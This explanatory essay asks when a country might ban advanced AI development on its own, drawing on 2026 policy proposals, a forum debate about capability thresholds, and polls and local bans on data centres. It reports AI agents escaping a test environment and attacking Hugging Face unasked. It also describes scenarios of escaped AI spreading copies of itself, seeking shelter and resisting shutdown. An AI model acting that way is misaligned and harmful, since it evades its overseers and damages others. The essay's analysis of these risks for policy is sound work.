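# When would a country ban AI development at home alone?

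## What is a domestic-only ban on AI?

A domestic-only ban on AI is a halt to advanced AI development that one country imposes within its own borders, without trying to force other countries to stop. A government might consider one if it fears what its AI companies are building, expects a rival state to keep building the same thing, and sees no prospect of an agreement binding both. In 2026 most writers on the subject assume that the home country, the one deciding whether to impose a ban, is the United States and that the rival is China, though neither has banned AI development.

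Such a ban would aim at systems more capable than those now on sale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary by company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term for AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In September 2026, however, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "Artificial Intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that this change stretches the term to cover today's AI as well. A ban on superintelligence would therefore outlaw ordinary chatbots if it used the new official sense, but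 not if it used the older one.

Most proposals are motivated by fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. A milder, related incident happened in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet on that scale would also cause spillover,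 which is harm to other countries from one country's AI failure.

### Four policies

A state in this position has four broad options. Under steady progress, it lets its companies develop AI at whatever pace the market and ordinary regulation produce. Under acceleration, it pushes them to go faster with public money, quicker permits or lighter rules, usually to beat the rival. Trump argued for acceleration in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", as reported in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A domestic-only ban stops development at home and leaves the rival free to continue. Under an enforced international ban, states impose a halt on one another, backed by inspection and the threat of sanctions or force.

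A legislature can pass a domestic-only ban by itself, but the rival's laboratories stay open and any danger from them remains. An enforced international ban would remove advanced AI from both countries. It requires years of diplomacy, inspectors whom both sides accept, and some willingness to punish a state that cheats.

People who want AI development to stop disagree over which ban to pursue. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) favours working for a global pause that lasts decades if possible. If no such pause can be had, his fallback is for the safety-minded companies in the lead to stop together for as long as their lead lasts and spend the time making AI safe. He uses "SURA" for the view, which he rejects, that people, companies and countries have a duty to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race goes on without them. In *Against strawmanning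 unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that this leaves out the better versions of stopping alone, such as a conditional pause, in which a developer stops, tells the others, and resumes if they do not follow. In the meantime, its staff work on safety research and products. Irving had companies in mind, but a state could pass a similar ban that expires on a fixed date unless a rival country has matched it. This would risk far less of the state's position than a permanent ban and would also put some pressure on the rival.

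### What a ban would stop

A ban on AI development could target different parts of the process. The most direct target is the training run, the long computation on thousands of chips that produces a new model. Irving distinguished a halt to all frontier training runs (those that produce the most capable models) from a wider halt that also covers small experiments aimed at making models more capable. The narrower halt is easier to enforce because a frontier run needs a very large data centre. But it still allows small experiments that yield better methods, so the first training run after the ban would produce a more capable model with the same chips.

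A state could instead restrict computing power, by capping how many chips a company may use for training or by refusing permits for new data centres. Or it could forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement when it happens with little human involvement, and the prospect of it alarmed many AI developers in 2026.

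Restricting the release of AI models is different from banning their development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts limits on computing power and on automated research as ways of slowing AI, but not a rule that makes companies hold back finished models for safety tests, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. The US government has already restricted releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. In June 2026, Amodei proposed formalising such powers. According to Jordan Ryan's summary in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), outside assessors would test every model above a set amount of computing power, and the state could block or reverse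 the deployment of any that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control or runaway automated research. Companies could still build these models, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because a system can escape while its makers are still testing it.

A country can also ban development and leave existing products in place. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) pointed out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today. So a domestic-only ban would first hurt investors and whoever would have gained from the next generation of models. Current users would notice little at first, but they might notice more as the rival's products improved and their own did not. Rodriguez noted in *China’s AI runs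 on American chips* that most Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. A government that banned only development would therefore find its citizens running newer foreign systems, and would have to decide whether to ban those too.

The last choice is what level of AI capability to ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American proposal closest to a domestic ban, a bill that would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy superintelligence. Its summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), extends the term to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", so the ban would also cover AGI. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, the bill would also pause the development of advanced models until a new federal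 regulator exists, with dissolution for companies that evade the ban and up to twenty years in prison for individuals. Because an American statute binds those within American jurisdiction, the bill would work as a domestic-only ban unless the government paired it with a treaty or with threats.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

The best-known calls for restraint in 2026 came from inside the AI companies, and they ask for much less than a ban. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Their only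 request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The signatories want the tools for slowing AI development built now, so that they can be used later if needed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, welcomed the distinction between building the tools and using them, because it let people sign who were unsure whether it was time to slow down. The signatories did not ask any country to go first because, they wrote, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop alone. The tools would serve an agreed slowdown among many developers, or possibly an enforced international ban. A country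 stopping by itself would not need most of them, since it would have nobody else's compliance to verify.

Amodei went further in his September essay, proposing a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where laws such as competition law prevent this. Third, the democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. The aim is to gain time, perhaps a year or two, before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use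 it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

The September plan also limits how much democracies can slow down. Amodei argued that they can slow only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore asked the US government to protect the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the measures: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on chip smuggling, and action against unauthorised distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to permit a slowdown and found no one with a clear answer.

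At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the terms reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that fails independent tests. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

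Some of these terms would temporarily stop particular work. The waiting period is a short ban on one use of one model, and a safety threshold that nobody could meet would amount to a ban until someone could meet it. But unlike a domestic-only ban, these terms allow development by default. It continues unless a model fails a test or is still in its waiting period, and the scheme is based on the assumption that American companies stay ahead.

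Amodei gives three reasons for refusing to go further: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason concerns a rival. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi pressed this point, asking Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Someone who answers yes opposes a domestic-only ban purely because it is domestic-only, and might change his mind if the rival turned out to matter less than he thought. Answering no would mean opposing a ban even if China didn't exist.

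### The standard objection

Most opponents of stopping alone argue that a rival would keep developing AI and, within months or a few years, catch up with the home country and overtake it. Whoever holds the most advanced AI gains a decisive advantage in war, intelligence and industry, they argue, so the home country would end up at the rival's mercy. They add that the home country would be no safer from AI, since the rival would be building the same dangerous systems, perhaps with less care. In Rodriguez's account of the American version, history's most powerful technology could end up in the hands of an authoritarian government. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, estimated the US lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts".

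Companies say much the same about one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, second-hand, Anthropic's position that a pause by a single laboratory would change who leads and achieve little else. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop.

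The objection depends on facts about the technology and the rival, and it might fail in two situations. The first could occur early in AI's development, if AI does not yet affect the balance of power between states. A country that falls behind would then lose sales and some prestige, but it would still be secure. If its voters had turned against AI, the government could tolerate those losses and give them a ban.

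The other case could arise even when AI matters a great deal. Suppose the government is convinced that nobody can yet control the systems its rival is rushing to build, so the rival's project will end in disaster, and expects that disaster to stay inside the rival's borders. It would then give up no advantage by dropping out of the race, and would be safest outside it. Both beliefs are necessary. If the government expected the rival to succeed, the standard objection would apply. If it expected the disaster to spread, it would have reason to stop the rival as well as itself, which takes an enforced international ban.

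## At what levels of AI capability could one country stop alone?

Both situations come from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. The post *We're all in this together* argued that most people racing to build superintelligence are mistaken about the danger, not malicious. In the comments, in December 2023 or later, two readers debated whether a major power could ever sensibly stay out of the race. Thane Ruthenis wanted an enforced international ban, while the other commenter thought every major power would have to accelerate.

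The other commenter began with a table of outcomes, sorted by how easily people could contain AI and by what other countries did. In the table, if a country banned AI while others accelerated, its government fell to those countries whenever AI could be contained, even if it sometimes escaped. If AI could not be contained, it decided everyone's future. The table left out a disaster that ruins only the country that causes it.

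Ruthenis was at first no more hopeful about stopping alone. In a list of eight scenarios, Ruthenis gave a country with an unenforced ban no chance of winning and assumed that a rival that carried on at a steady pace would certainly win. Ruthenis described levels at which a domestic-only ban might work only when the conversation turned to AI systems of different strengths. The description is a few lines long, and Ruthenis ends it by doubting whether it is useful.

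### The three thresholds

Ruthenis's argument has one variable, X, the capability of the AI that countries can build, and three thresholds that X passes as it rises. At the backlash threshold, D, the risk of accidents is so high that the public wants a ban however useful AI is. At the security threshold, G, AI begins to affect the balance of power between states. Above the spillover threshold, C, an AI disaster in one country would reach the others. Ruthenis assumes the order is 0 < D < G < C, which divides X into four ranges.

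| Capability | Steady progress | Acceleration | Domestic-only ban | Enforced international ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below D | Viable | Viable | Not viable | Not viable |
| D to G | Viable | Not viable | Viable | Not viable |
| G to C | Not viable | Viable | Sometimes viable | Viable |
| Above C | Not viable | Viable | Not viable | Viable |

Below D, AI is useful and few people fear it, so a government can leave its companies alone or push them to go faster. Voters have no reason to want a ban, and no state would threaten another over a technology that seems safe.

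Between D and G, the public wants AI gone and the government has no security reason to refuse, so it can pass a domestic-only ban. Acceleration is no longer an option because the government would be promoting something its voters hate. Oddly, steady progress remains one, even though Ruthenis defines D as the point where society "would never want it". Perhaps this is because acceleration requires the government to act against its voters, while steady progress can continue if the legislature stalls for years and companies keep developing AI.

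An enforced international ban isn't yet viable, because a government that doesn't expect much from AI won't take risks to stop others from building it. Countries could still agree to stop below G, without threats to enforce the ban, if the public in each of them wanted it. They already sign treaties on matters that have little to do with the balance of power.

Above G, steady progress is no longer viable because each country gains by going slightly faster than the other. Acceleration becomes viable again, though it is no more popular with the public than before. Ruthenis doesn't explain why voters who would give up every benefit of AI would accept acceleration for security. They might fear a foreign power more than accidents, or the government might overrule them. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls it a "suicide region" when Washington and Beijing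 both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

An enforced international ban also becomes viable above G, because a state may then risk a confrontation to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A ban at home alone is viable only if the government strongly expects that the rival will lose control of its AI and that the damage will stay in the rival's territory.

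Above C, a country that stops alone still suffers the disaster its rival causes. It can try to win the race safely or try to stop everyone. Ruthenis thinks the choice depends on the country's chance of winning, and the earlier list of scenarios includes Ruthenis's guesses at those chances. If both countries rush flat out, each has a 1% chance of winning, because an uncontrolled AI will probably defeat them both. If both respect a ban, each has a 50% chance of coming out ahead in the long run. If one tries to enforce a ban and the other rushes, they fight and both lose. On these numbers, trying to enforce a ban is better than racing if the rival gives in more than one time in fifty. This conclusion holds even if the guesses are far off, as long as a flat-out race almost always ends in disaster.

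"Viable" here means that a government could reasonably adopt the policy, given its interests and voters, not that it will. At least two policies are viable at every level. Between G and C, a government could justify racing, stopping alone or threatening its rival, depending on what it believes about the technology.

### Two routes to a ban

According to the table, a country could stop alone because of a backlash at capability levels between D and G, or because of a local disaster at levels between G and C.

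A country could take the backlash route without an opinion on whether anyone can control advanced AI. Voters might want a ban because of accidents that engineers could eventually prevent. The government also doesn't need to predict what the rival will do, since by assumption the rival gains little of military value by continuing.

But a ban passed this way may not last. Ruthenis uses a single X for the whole world, but a domestic-only ban freezes capability in one country and lets it rise in the other. Once the rival's AI approaches G, the home country has a new security problem. It must then resume development, enforce a ban on the rival, or come to believe that the rival's project will fail. How long the ban lasts depends on how quickly the rival gets from D to G. A government that foresees this might refuse to pass the ban, even though AI is still below G.

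The local-disaster route depends on the beliefs of security officials, and public opinion hardly matters. It is also much more demanding, because the officials must be nearly certain that the rival would lose control. If they think the chance is only 50%, then staying out of the race leaves their country with a 50% chance of facing a rival with a working decisive weapon. That risk could lead it to race, even though, as *Nuclear fallacy* points out, nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. Formal models can show how certain a government would have to be for given stakes.

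The other commenter doubted that officials could reach this certainty in time. The commenter argued in *We're all in this together* that as long as the evidence is unclear, governments must assume people can control advanced AI and must build their own. Only building advanced AI and testing many versions of it would settle the question, and by then the race would be over. Warnings might also backfire, because an official who hears that superintelligence could depose governments within hours may conclude that the country needs its own immediately.

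Ruthenis agreed that this was hard to present and suggested a different comparison. Suppose an industry wanted to use a device as an energy source, but building it might crack the planet. Governments might well ban it, because nobody would want the explosion. However, a threat to the whole planet is a reason for an enforced international ban. To choose a domestic-only ban, officials would have to believe that the explosion would ruin the rival but stop at its borders. Ruthenis also argued that a state worried enough to ban AI at home would try to stop its rival too, so few states would adopt a domestic-only ban because they expected a local disaster.

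### Could the thresholds come in another order?

Ruthenis argues that D is low because modern societies are cautious and prefer things as they are, so the desire for a ban would grow quickly with the danger. But Ruthenis gives no argument for placing D below G, or G below C. Of the six possible orders, only the assumed one (D, G, C) keeps both routes open, because the backlash route requires D to come before G and the local-disaster route requires G to come before C. If the order is C, G, D, a country can never viably stop alone.

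There is good evidence that governments began to treat AI as a security matter early. One commenter cited American efforts in 2023 to cut off China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese factories stripping thousands of gaming graphics cards for use in AI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes a later step, the July 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race", in which the Trump administration predicted overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages for whichever country achieves dominance in AI.

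*The Myth of the AI Race* argues that AI is not a contest with a single winner, because the United States and China are on different paths to leadership in it. If this is right, AI could be far from deciding the balance of power even though officials in Washington act as if it will. G can therefore mean either the level at which AI affects the balance of power or the level at which governments believe it does, and AI could reach these levels years apart. The belief matters more for the backlash route, because officials who think security is at stake will resist a ban whether or not they are right.

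By that measure the United States passed G no later than July 2025, and arguably in 2023. The backlash route would have been open there only if the public had wanted a ban before then. Public opposition could still produce a ban afterwards, but it would have to overcome the security argument, which is harder than what Ruthenis had in mind. If officials came to accept that there is no single finish line, the believed G would rise again and the backlash route might reopen.

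The order of G and C is harder to judge. If owners can direct their AI, G probably comes first, because an AI capable of damaging other countries by accident could probably also be used to damage them on purpose, so it would already matter to security. But the local-disaster route is about systems that nobody can direct. A program that spreads by itself and damages every network it reaches gives no country an advantage over another, so an AI of that kind could pass C while it was still useless as a weapon.

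Ruthenis's views about escaped AI also suggest that C is low. Elsewhere in the thread, Ruthenis argued that an AI might need to be only a bit smarter than people, and able to do more things in parallel, to defeat humanity. It could persuade one country to shelter it, win over a social movement, or scatter so many copies of itself that finding them all takes too long. An AI like that wouldn't stay in the country that built it. If Ruthenis is right, the range between G and C is narrow and may not exist.

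Suppose instead that C falls between D and G. Voters could still get a domestic-only ban, which would protect them from accidents in their own laboratories but not in the rival's. Their government would therefore have a reason to seek an enforced international ban below G, where such a ban isn't viable according to the table.

Even in the assumed order, the ranges might be too short to matter, because they measure capability and the time they cover depends on how fast AI improves. If AI took three months to get from D to G, most legislatures would still be debating a ban when the security argument against it began to apply. Putting everything on one scale is also a simplification. AI could pass G by being good at breaking into computers and C by being good at designing pathogens, and these abilities don't have to improve together.

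### How to tell when AI has passed a threshold

The evidence for D would come from surveys and elections. Since D is the point where benefits stop counting, good survey evidence would be a majority that still wants a ban months after the last accident, and after hearing what it would give up, such as faster medical research. A majority that only wants AI slowed down or regulated isn't enough. Candidates losing elections because they opposed a ban would be stronger evidence than any survey.

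A government that believes AI has passed G restricts exports, classifies research and has its intelligence agencies study foreign models. American officials showed this belief when they used export controls against Anthropic's models in 2026. Whether AI actually affects the balance of power is a separate question that has to be answered by looking at results, such as whether the country with better AI can get into networks that the other cannot defend, or whether military planners on both sides have changed their estimates of who would win a war.

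C is the hardest to detect in time, since the only conclusive evidence would be a disaster that crosses a border. Testers can get weaker evidence by checking whether a model can copy itself to outside computers, pay for its own computing power and survive attempts to shut it down. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI can escape a laboratory, but it is far from showing that AI has passed C.

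### The strength of an AI that nobody controls

The other commenter replied without disputing each threshold, proposing that the important quantity is how much stronger an uncontrollable AI is than the strongest controllable one. At any time there is a strongest model that people can contain, meaning one that mostly works for them and won't deliberately betray them. There is also a strongest model that the world's existing computers, data and robots could support. Until recently the two were the same, because nobody had enough computing power to make a dangerous model.

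The commenter measured an AI's strength by its utility, meaning what it can do with given resources. An AI with twice the utility in tank warfare would win with half the tanks. The commenter thought an AI might manage this, but probably couldn't win with a tenth or a hundredth of the tanks. The commenter also guessed that controllable AI was already at least 100 times as effective as people at designing living organisms, but less than 1.1 times as effective for chips and algorithms. These guesses are much too old to describe the AI of late 2026, but they illustrate how widely the advantage can vary between tasks.

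Let r be the utility of the strongest uncontrollable AI divided by that of the strongest controllable one. If r is below about 2, the commenter argued, countries must accelerate. People with controllable AI can hold off an escaped system as long as their side has at least two thirds of the world's physical resources, whereas people without AI lose to anyone who has it. If r is between 2 and 100, an escape is a serious crisis, and the controllable systems need about 99% of the resources to hold it off. If r is above 100, AI systems decide the long-term future whatever governments do, and slowing down delays this only a little.

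The commenter didn't derive the figures of two thirds and 99%, but a calculation reproduces them. Suppose that each side's strength is its resources multiplied by its utility, that the escaped systems have r times the utility of the controllable ones, and that the controllable systems hold a share s of all resources. The controllable systems are stronger if s > r(1 − s), or s > r/(1 + r). With r = 2, they need more than two thirds of all resources. With r = 100, they need just over 99%.

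A low ratio weakens the case for stopping alone. The rival could contain its AI most of the time and recover when containment failed, so it would gain a powerful technology without a disaster. The commenter added that a country whose own AI escapes can still study how it got out, question a disabled copy to predict its next move, and build countermeasures with the AI it still controls. A country that banned AI could do none of these things. Ruthenis expected everyone to lose control of such a contest quickly, but agreed that governments would be willing to enter it.

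With a ratio far above 100, the rival would almost certainly lose control, but an AI that strong would be very unlikely to stay within the rival's borders, so banning AI only at home would offer no safety. The local-disaster route therefore needs a ratio high enough for the rival's project to fail but low enough for other countries to contain the result. Nobody knows whether the real ratio is in that range. The commenter asked whether any experiment could measure it, and considered a government that gives a 90% chance to a ratio of 2, which would be a reason to build AI as fast as possible, and a 10% chance to a ratio of 1,000, which would be a reason not to build it. The commenter put the resulting chance of catastrophe at almost 10% and left open what a government should do.

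Treating r as a single number also has problems. An escaped AI might need only a large enough advantage at one task, such as designing pathogens. The commenter admitted that defending against some attacks takes far more resources than making them, in which case two thirds of the world's resources might not be enough even when r is 2. An escaped system that uses its resources more effectively can also accumulate them faster, so a majority that is safe today may shrink.

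The same calculation suggests a ban could lower a country's own spillover threshold. Suppose an AI escapes in the rival country and seizes a fifth of the world's resources. If it were four times as effective as everyone else, it would be as strong as all of them combined. A country that had stopped developing AI would have to defend itself with older systems, which would put it at a greater disadvantage than if it had continued. Some disasters it could have kept out before the ban might then reach it.

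## When does public opposition produce a ban?

A backlash leads to a domestic-only ban if the public wants one and the government has no security reason to refuse. By 2026 the American public was upset about AI, but the federal government already believed that security was at stake. American towns and counties are a better test because they have no responsibility for national defence, yet they decide whether companies may build data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. In 2026 dozens of towns and counties voted for bans or limits, while Congress banned neither data centres nor AI development.

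### What the polls asked

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they already did before AI agents began escaping from test environments in the summer of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed on 17–23 February thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found almost the same, with 64% answering "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

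People who think AI is moving too fast might want anything from safety tests to a permanent ban, and pollsters who asked about stopping got very different answers depending on the choices they offered. The survey company Verasight asked about a pause that would end once regulation caught up (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, asked separately about superhuman AI and "expert-level" AI (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). It gives its survey method in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Politico asked whether development should pause or continue, in a poll summarised in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University gave people four options, including slowing down, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Korean news report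 by 최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, gives the sample for the Quinnipiac poll.

| Poll | US adults surveyed | Position | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000, September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
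| Same survey | Same sample | No expert-level AI until proven safe and controllable | 40% |
| Same survey | Same sample | No expert-level AI ever | 17% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202, 24–27 September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |

Support for stopping AI was 18 points lower in Quinnipiac's poll than in Politico's, though the two ran less than two weeks apart. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow AI down instead, and 47% did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that the public would rather slow AI than stop it. Many people who say yes to a "pause" therefore probably want something milder than a stop.

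Almost all the support in the table is for stopping until some condition is met. The only figure for a permanent ban is the 17% who never want expert-level AI. The United States had therefore not reached the backlash threshold, where the public wants a ban whatever the benefits. However, a condition can be so strict that it has the same effect as a permanent ban. If scientists never agree that superhuman AI is safe, the halt supported by 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey would be permanent.

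None of the questions in the table specified what China would do, which is the most important detail for a domestic-only ban. Other questions give some idea of how voters weigh competition with China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But 최 notes that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay competitive with China. Voters who hold both views would accept slower development, but might not accept a domestic-only ban.

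### The bans that voters got

Data centres are far less popular than a poll about "AI" would suggest. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Gallup Poll finds strong opposition to local data centers*. Some of the opposition to data centres is weakly held. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) offered a neutral option, 30% chose it and 49% were opposed.

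Opposition to data centres won almost everywhere it was put to a vote in 2026. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, a site that tracks American elections, of at least 50 ballot measures on data centres that year. Of the 47 decided by 4 November, 46 favoured tighter limits. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Ohio voters approved 21 restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists several that won more than 70% of the vote.

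Many of the ballot measures on data centres only tighten zoning rules, but The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction outright. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

State governments have been more cautious. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new data centers and that the governor of Texas froze several projects until they passed an audit. In November voters in Texas, Georgia and Maine elected governors who had called for statewide pauses.

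These votes partly support the idea that an upset public gets its ban when security is not at stake. A county board doesn't have to consider what China will do, and it can refuse a permit when residents object. But the county loses only some tax revenue and construction work, and its residents can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A country that banned AI development would give up much more, so the ease of local bans is weak evidence that a government with no security worries would pass a national one.

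### What stops a national ban

Large numbers of people have wanted a pause for years without getting one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling from 2023 in which about 60% supported a six-month pause on advanced AI. It presents rising public fear as one sign that governments will come to see a moratorium as in their own interest. Public fear can have this effect only if officials share it or would lose elections by ignoring it.

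Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed bills in Congress that would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI* in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. Without the export ban, companies could send abroad the chips they were no longer allowed to install at home. The export ban could also slow any rival that relies on American chips, so the bills go somewhat further than a domestic-only ban. But they would not stop a rival from building data centres with its own chips, and the Free Beacon dismisses the plan as unilateral disarmament.

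Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that it would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. The pause at home would not depend on those efforts succeeding. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

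The midterm elections in November slightly improved those odds. Democrats won the House, and Casar told them to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a national moratorium on data centres (*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*), but a majority in the House alone takes 218 votes. President Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain, and his term runs until January 2029. Until then, a ban would need either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Voters can replace the House every two years but may have to wait up to four to replace a president, and AI may change a great deal in that time.

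It is also unclear how many people base their vote on AI. A New York Times and Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September found that 61% opposed building AI data centres in the US and 38% supported a total ban on new ones. Yet most voters prioritised the economy and foreign policy, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Exit polls in November suggest that AI played a bigger role. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Both results can be true, because a voter can consider AI a major factor and still care more about the economy. Ruddock, who supports the campaigns against data centres, concedes that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

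In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails. A candidate can satisfy these voters by promising safety tests, which is much easier than promising a ban.

Most of the organised money also comes from opponents of a ban. Two groups dominated AI spending in the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million in favour of light regulation. Public First, which has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million in favour of stricter regulation. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, but many of them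 had safe seats, and the group lost several of its riskier bets. Still, a candidate who wanted to end AI development could expect little help from either group.

### What the states have done

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate advanced AI development without banning it or limiting how powerful a model a company may train. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois passed a similar law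 that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A state could go further and forbid the training of frontier models, but companies could move the work to another state and sell the results nationwide. Congress can also override state laws, and Leading the Future backs candidates who want a single national framework. Voters dislike the idea of overriding state AI laws, and it did worse than any other proposal in the June survey behind AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The same voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered, so the state laws are fairly close to what the public says it wants.

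### Do opponents of data centres fear AI?

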